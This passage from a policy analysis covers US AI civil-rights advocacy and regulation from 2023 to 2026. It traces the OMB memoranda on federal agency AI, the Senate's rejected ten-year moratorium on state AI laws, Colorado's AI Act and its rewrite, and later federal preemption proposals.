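Bagchi gave his clearest support to a much less contentious AI bill, the Expanding AI Voices Act. When the House science committee approved it in September 2024, he said in a Leadership Conference statement that he hoped the full House would pass it that session. He thought that funding AI research at minority-serving institutions would give their communities some power over the technology and train a more diverse workforce. He also warned in the statement that "research alone does not solve for the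 risks". The bill would fund research, including on discrimination, but would not require companies to stop discriminating.

He also backed two election bills sponsored by Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. One would restrict deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, and the other would require labels on political advertisements made with AI. In 2024, Klobuchar tried and failed to pass them by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In the Leadership Conference's *The Center for Civil Rights and Technology Applauds Klobuchar Efforts*, Bagchi called disinformation "voter suppression in sheep's clothing" and said the bills were "by no means dead".

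By contrast, Wiley gave the coalition's response to the Senate's AI roadmap, a plan for AI legislation that Schumer and three other senators published in May 2024. In the Leadership Conference's *AI Roadmap Reflects a Step Toward Bipartisanship*, Wiley welcomed it as a "first small step" but said its focus on innovation and industry overshadowed the harm AI could do. A few participants in the Center's May meeting blamed this focus on the technology industry's large presence at the forums Schumer had held beforehand. Bagchi had praised the forums' guest list while at Chamber of Progress.

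### The coalition's requests in 2026

The Leadership Conference's demands in July 2026 were largely the same as in Bagchi's time. In its *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), the coalition and its allies asked for bias testing, independent audits and limits on data collection. They wanted the rules enforced by the FTC, by state attorneys general and through a private right of action, the same three-part system Bagchi had praised in April 2024. He had also thanked one of the commission's three leaders, North Carolina Democrat Valerie Foushee, for her work on the Expanding AI Voices Act.

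Disparate-impact liability had become a more urgent issue because the Trump administration was trying to eliminate it. The groups argued that requiring victims to prove intent would give companies a reason to stay ignorant of what their systems did. This is a good argument for writing disparate-impact liability into law, since companies can avoid creating evidence against themselves by not testing their systems.

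The coalition had also hardened its position on preemption. In 2024, Bagchi had raised "concerns" about it while welcoming a bill that would have overridden many state privacy laws. In 2026, the groups wanted no preemption language at all. They also wrote more about jobs and asked for money to retrain workers displaced by AI, which advocates had discussed at the Center's meeting in May 2024.

The groups cited a poll by the Center and Voss Research and Strategy in which 75% of respondents said companies should have to prove that AI systems used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing do not discriminate. Support crossed party lines. But the Center was polling on its own proposal, and agreement with the principle does not show how much cost or litigation people would accept.

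The Center used the figure again on 5 August 2026, after the Senate Commerce Committee took up several technology bills, including some to strengthen privacy for people under 18. In the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup*, the Center and seven other groups called the session a "missed opportunity" because none of the bills protected people from what AI does with their data.

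## Presidential AI orders and the dispute over state AI laws

A president can set rules for the federal government, a very large user of AI, without new laws from Congress. President Biden did so on 30 October 2023, a week before the Leadership Conference announced Bagchi's appointment. His Executive Order 14110 covered federal agencies, which use AI in benefits, policing and border control, but it could not make private landlords or employers test software. The order left the detailed rules for agencies to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management.

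### What Biden's rules required of agencies

OMB issued the rules on 28 March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10. They applied to "rights-impacting" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to government services. Software that marks a benefits claim as probable fraud could qualify. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to bring these systems into compliance or stop using them.

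Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its purpose, benefits, risks and data in writing, and test it in realistic conditions. An office that had not helped develop the system had to review it. The agency also had to look for unequal effects across groups, reduce any algorithmic discrimination and consult affected communities. Once the system was in use, the agency had to monitor it, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and give them a way to appeal to a human. These duties closely resemble what the Center asked of private companies a year later in its Innovation Framework.

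The memorandum also let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that complying would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical agency operations. The agency had to report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The exception for operations posed the greater risk to civil rights because the agency itself judged whether the disruption was serious enough. The rules did not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

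Bagchi discussed the order on the Leadership Conference's podcast in late January 2024. The "OMB guidance" he mentioned must have been the November 2023 draft, since the final memorandum came out two months after the podcast. He called the order and the guidance the biggest development so far in AI regulation. He said the Center's staff and the coalition's members had worked hard on their feedback to ensure that "all the loopholes are closed", but did not specify which ones. For the rest of the year, he planned to hold agencies to their promises and to publish information sheets on what the order meant for housing, health and justice.

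### What Trump ended, kept and renamed

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, which directed agencies to promote AI with minimal regulatory burden, according to Center Forward (2026). The OMB memorandum stayed in place until 3 April, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21.

The new memorandum kept much of the old one. OMB merged the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into "high-impact AI". Agencies still had to test these systems before deployment, assess their likely effects (including on civil rights), monitor them, provide human oversight and offer appeals. Chief AI officers could still grant waivers, and agencies got another year to comply.

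OMB removed the explicit duties to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and to let them opt out where practicable. An agency could now test its fraud software for overall accuracy with much less pressure to compare the errors for Black and white claimants, even though an acceptable overall figure can hide a disparity, as the pymetrics records showed.

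Bagchi apparently still led the Center in April 2025, but it is unclear whether he commented publicly on the revocation or the new memorandum. His podcast remarks came too early to show what he thought of either.

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI", requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The administration published its AI Action Plan the same day. In *The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology Responds*, Montoya-Boyer, then the Center's senior director, said "There is no such thing as woke AI," only AI that discriminates and AI that works. She called the order "a license to discriminate for profit".

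Montoya-Boyer also said that the plan recommended removing federal safeguards against misinformation and discrimination. That was an overstatement, because the plan proposed deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk, which was a weak safeguard because it was voluntary. She had better grounds for warning that the plan revived the campaign against state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier.

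### The moratorium in Congress

That campaign began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had also handled the privacy bills. The committee released its part of a Republican budget bill on 11 May 2025 and approved it on 14 May, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). The text barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The full House passed the bill on 22 May.

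In June the Senate Commerce Committee made the ban a condition of federal broadband funding, so states would have to choose between regulating AI and receiving the money. The Senate text described this as a "temporary pause", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The committee probably tied the ban to funding because Senate rules let a budget bill pass with a simple majority only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue.

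Montoya-Boyer signed a letter of 20 May from the Leadership Conference's Center to a House subcommittee. The Center argued that AI companies were making billions and did not need protection from Congress. It also warned that the public would be "left without redress" when a system denied someone life-saving care or scammers used AI to defraud older people. This overstated the danger, because federal civil-rights and consumer law would have stayed in force. But those laws depend heavily on federal agencies choosing to enforce them, and the EEOC and FTC have since abandoned disparate-impact cases.

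The June letter from more than 50 organisations was more specific about what states would lose. The Leadership Conference and its allies named laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require independent testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition. They wrote that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by such systems were Black. They also listed laws in Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico on disclosing the use of AI in political advertisements.

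The groups' broader legal objection was that the moratorium covered "automated decision systems", a term wide enough to include almost any computerized process. A company accused of violating an ordinary state civil-rights or privacy law might therefore claim protection because it had used software. The groups asked senators to delete the whole provision, which they said "cannot be saved through edits". They acknowledged that some of them were still arguing over individual state bills.

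The signers included the ACLU, the NAACP, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Service Employees International Union, as well as two of Bagchi's former employers, AAJC and the Open Technology Institute. Bagchi's name is on neither letter. It is unclear whether he made his own statement about the moratorium.

### The case for stopping the states

Supporters mainly argued that companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules. A firm that sells hiring software nationally might have to run a test for Colorado, write a report for New York and send a notice in Illinois. Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wrote that state and local lawmakers had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in under six months, and that conflicting laws hurt small businesses most. According to the IAPP, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, also presented the moratorium as a way to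 help small companies, not Big Tech.

Conflicting laws impose real compliance costs, but counting bills overstates them because most bills never become law. Sean Heather, also of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, told Congress that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. Europe had already passed a common AI law, so his comparison better supports replacing state rules with national ones than suspending state rules while Congress decides whether to write any.

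Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute addressed the worry about civil-rights law in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*. He argued that states could still pass rules that treated all technologies alike. On this reading, Colorado could punish a landlord for discriminating with or without software but could not write rules just for the software. The coalition feared that courts would read the ban more broadly. Even on Thierer's reading, states would have lost the power to require testing designed for AI, which was the Center's main demand.

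Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had signed the country's best-known AI discrimination law, but his spokesman told the IAPP that Polis generally favoured a moratorium to give Congress time to find a "true 50-state solution".

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Lawmakers were reluctant to undercut what states had already done on privacy and AI voice cloning, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, initially supported the moratorium but turned against it because she thought it could weaken protections for children, creators and conservatives. The count makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort in the Senate, also voted for removal once it was clear the provision would fail.

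### What Chamber of Progress wanted from the states

It is unclear whether Bagchi's employer, Chamber of Progress, supported the moratorium. The group opposed AI discrimination bills in Colorado and Maryland, but that does not show that it wanted Congress to stop every state from passing such laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported the moratorium, is a separate organisation.

Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, was the first broad state law of its kind. It required companies that make or use AI for decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care to assess risks, take reasonable steps against discrimination and publish information about how they used AI, according to News From The States. The act gave the Center much of the testing it wanted but not the private right of action, because only the state attorney general could enforce the law.

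Kouri Marshall, who handled state policy in the region for Chamber of Progress, wrote to a Colorado Senate committee in April 2024 opposing the bill. After the legislature passed it, he asked Polis to veto it. Bagchi was at the Center at the time.

The Center wanted a legal duty to assess AI used in consequential decisions. In the April letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) agreed that discrimination was wrong but argued that a law about AI "ignores offline discrimination", and preferred to strengthen Colorado's existing civil-rights laws. The two approaches are compatible, and the Center also wanted stronger general protection against disparate impact. But such protection alone would not solve the problem of hidden discrimination that Bagchi had raised.

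Marshall argued that people cannot always trace a biased result to its source, which might be the training data or the person who approved the decision. This is a fair objection to punishing one company for another's mistake, but a weaker one to testing, because a company can measure unequal results before it knows their cause. Markey's AI Civil Rights Act would address the problem by giving developers and deployers separate duties.

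**Disclosure.** The Center asked for transparency "so that people know when AI systems are being used". In its veto request, Chamber of Progress (2024) warned that Colorado's rules would reveal "essential business intelligence" to competitors and discourage smaller platforms from experimenting. The two groups were partly discussing different kinds of disclosure. Telling a tenant that software scored their application reveals very little, while publishing details of training data could reveal more. Colorado's act also let companies withhold trade secrets.

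Marshall welcomed the Colorado bill's safe harbor, which favored companies that had followed specified steps. Bagchi had asked Congress for safe harbors in 2023 on behalf of the same employer. In its May 2025 letter, the Center did not ask for a safe harbor and wrote that companies "ought to be held accountable for the technology they create".

Chamber of Progress opposed one of Maryland's bills in 2025, arguing that small firms might need more time than large ones to find and correct discrimination. Brianna January, its Northeast lobbyist, opposed a companion bill and again argued for stronger general civil-rights law. Extra time is a modest request that a legislature could grant while keeping the testing requirement.

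**Preemption.** The Center opposed the moratorium outright. The Colorado letters concern the content of a state law, not whether Congress should displace it.

In a later letter, Marshall asked a Colorado task force to recommend delaying the act and replacing its general approach with rules for particular sectors. The letter's year should be 2024, because a copy already existed in January 2025. Its printed date is 17 December 2025, which would put it after Bagchi's return (Chamber of Progress, 2025).

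In March 2026, after Bagchi had returned, Chamber of Progress (2026) opposed a Maryland bill on AI chatbots because it could limit residents' access to tools for education and accessibility. The letter was not about discrimination or preemption. It is unclear whether Bagchi has addressed state AI laws, preemption or disparate impact in his own name since September 2025. His return to Chamber of Progress does not show that he has dropped the views he expressed at the Center, or that he privately disagrees with his current employer.

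### Federal pressure on the states since the moratorium

The Center, under Montoya-Boyer, kept up its opposition. Hank Johnson, the senior Democrat on the House Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet, entered her September 2025 letter into the record of a hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reports that Republicans tried and failed in December to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump then turned to an executive order.

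Chris MacKenzie wrote in *President Signs Preemption Executive Order* that the order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from states that had passed AI safeguards. MacKenzie's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI regulation, and its president predicted that the order would hit "a brick wall in the courts". VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) wrote in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* that the order singled out Colorado's AI Act but did not itself preempt any state law. A president cannot displace state law by order alone, because that takes an act of Congress or an agency using power that Congress has given it.

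The order had mixed results in its first six months. The Justice Department intervened in a court challenge to Colorado's act, and the court blocked enforcement, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The administration was behind schedule on other parts of the order. By late June the Commerce Department had not published its list of "onerous" state laws, so the Federal Communications Commission was still waiting to consider a national disclosure standard. The FTC had not explained how far its authority over deceptive practices overrides state law.

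Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act from February to June 2026, and that spring they repealed and rewrote it with support from both parties. Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the state Senate, told CBS News that the original had driven some technology businesses away. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the replacement covers technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings or recommendations for consequential decisions. A company must notify people when it uses AI in such a decision.

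Bagchi's rejected job applicant would learn from a notice that software was involved, but the notice alone would not reveal a disparity. How the new law will work also depends on rules that the state's Department of Law proposed on 11 August. Businesses were still commenting on them in September, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026) shows.

In Congress, supporters of preemption moved to narrower proposals. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked in January for temporary preemption of "certain" state laws while Congress wrote a national framework. On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*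 (2026). The draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, ArcaMax reported. Unlike the moratorium, it included federal rules, and the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

The draft's effect on discrimination law depends largely on the word "development". It might override a state rule requiring vendors to test tenant-screening software before selling it, but not a rule about how landlords use that software. Americans for Responsible Innovation publicized a similar objection from more than 200 state lawmakers, who warned that the draft would override laws against developing AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers. Vendor rules matter a great deal because landlords usually cannot inspect the training data.

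Within two weeks, more than 130 groups had urged congressional leaders to reject the draft, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, to which the Leadership Conference wrote in July, had already declined to support it in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026).

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for the most advanced AI systems. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said they had developed it as part of the same framework (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By the autumn Congress had still not passed a general preemption of state AI laws. States could keep enforcing theirs unless a court stopped them, but they risked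 federal lawsuits and the loss of broadband money.
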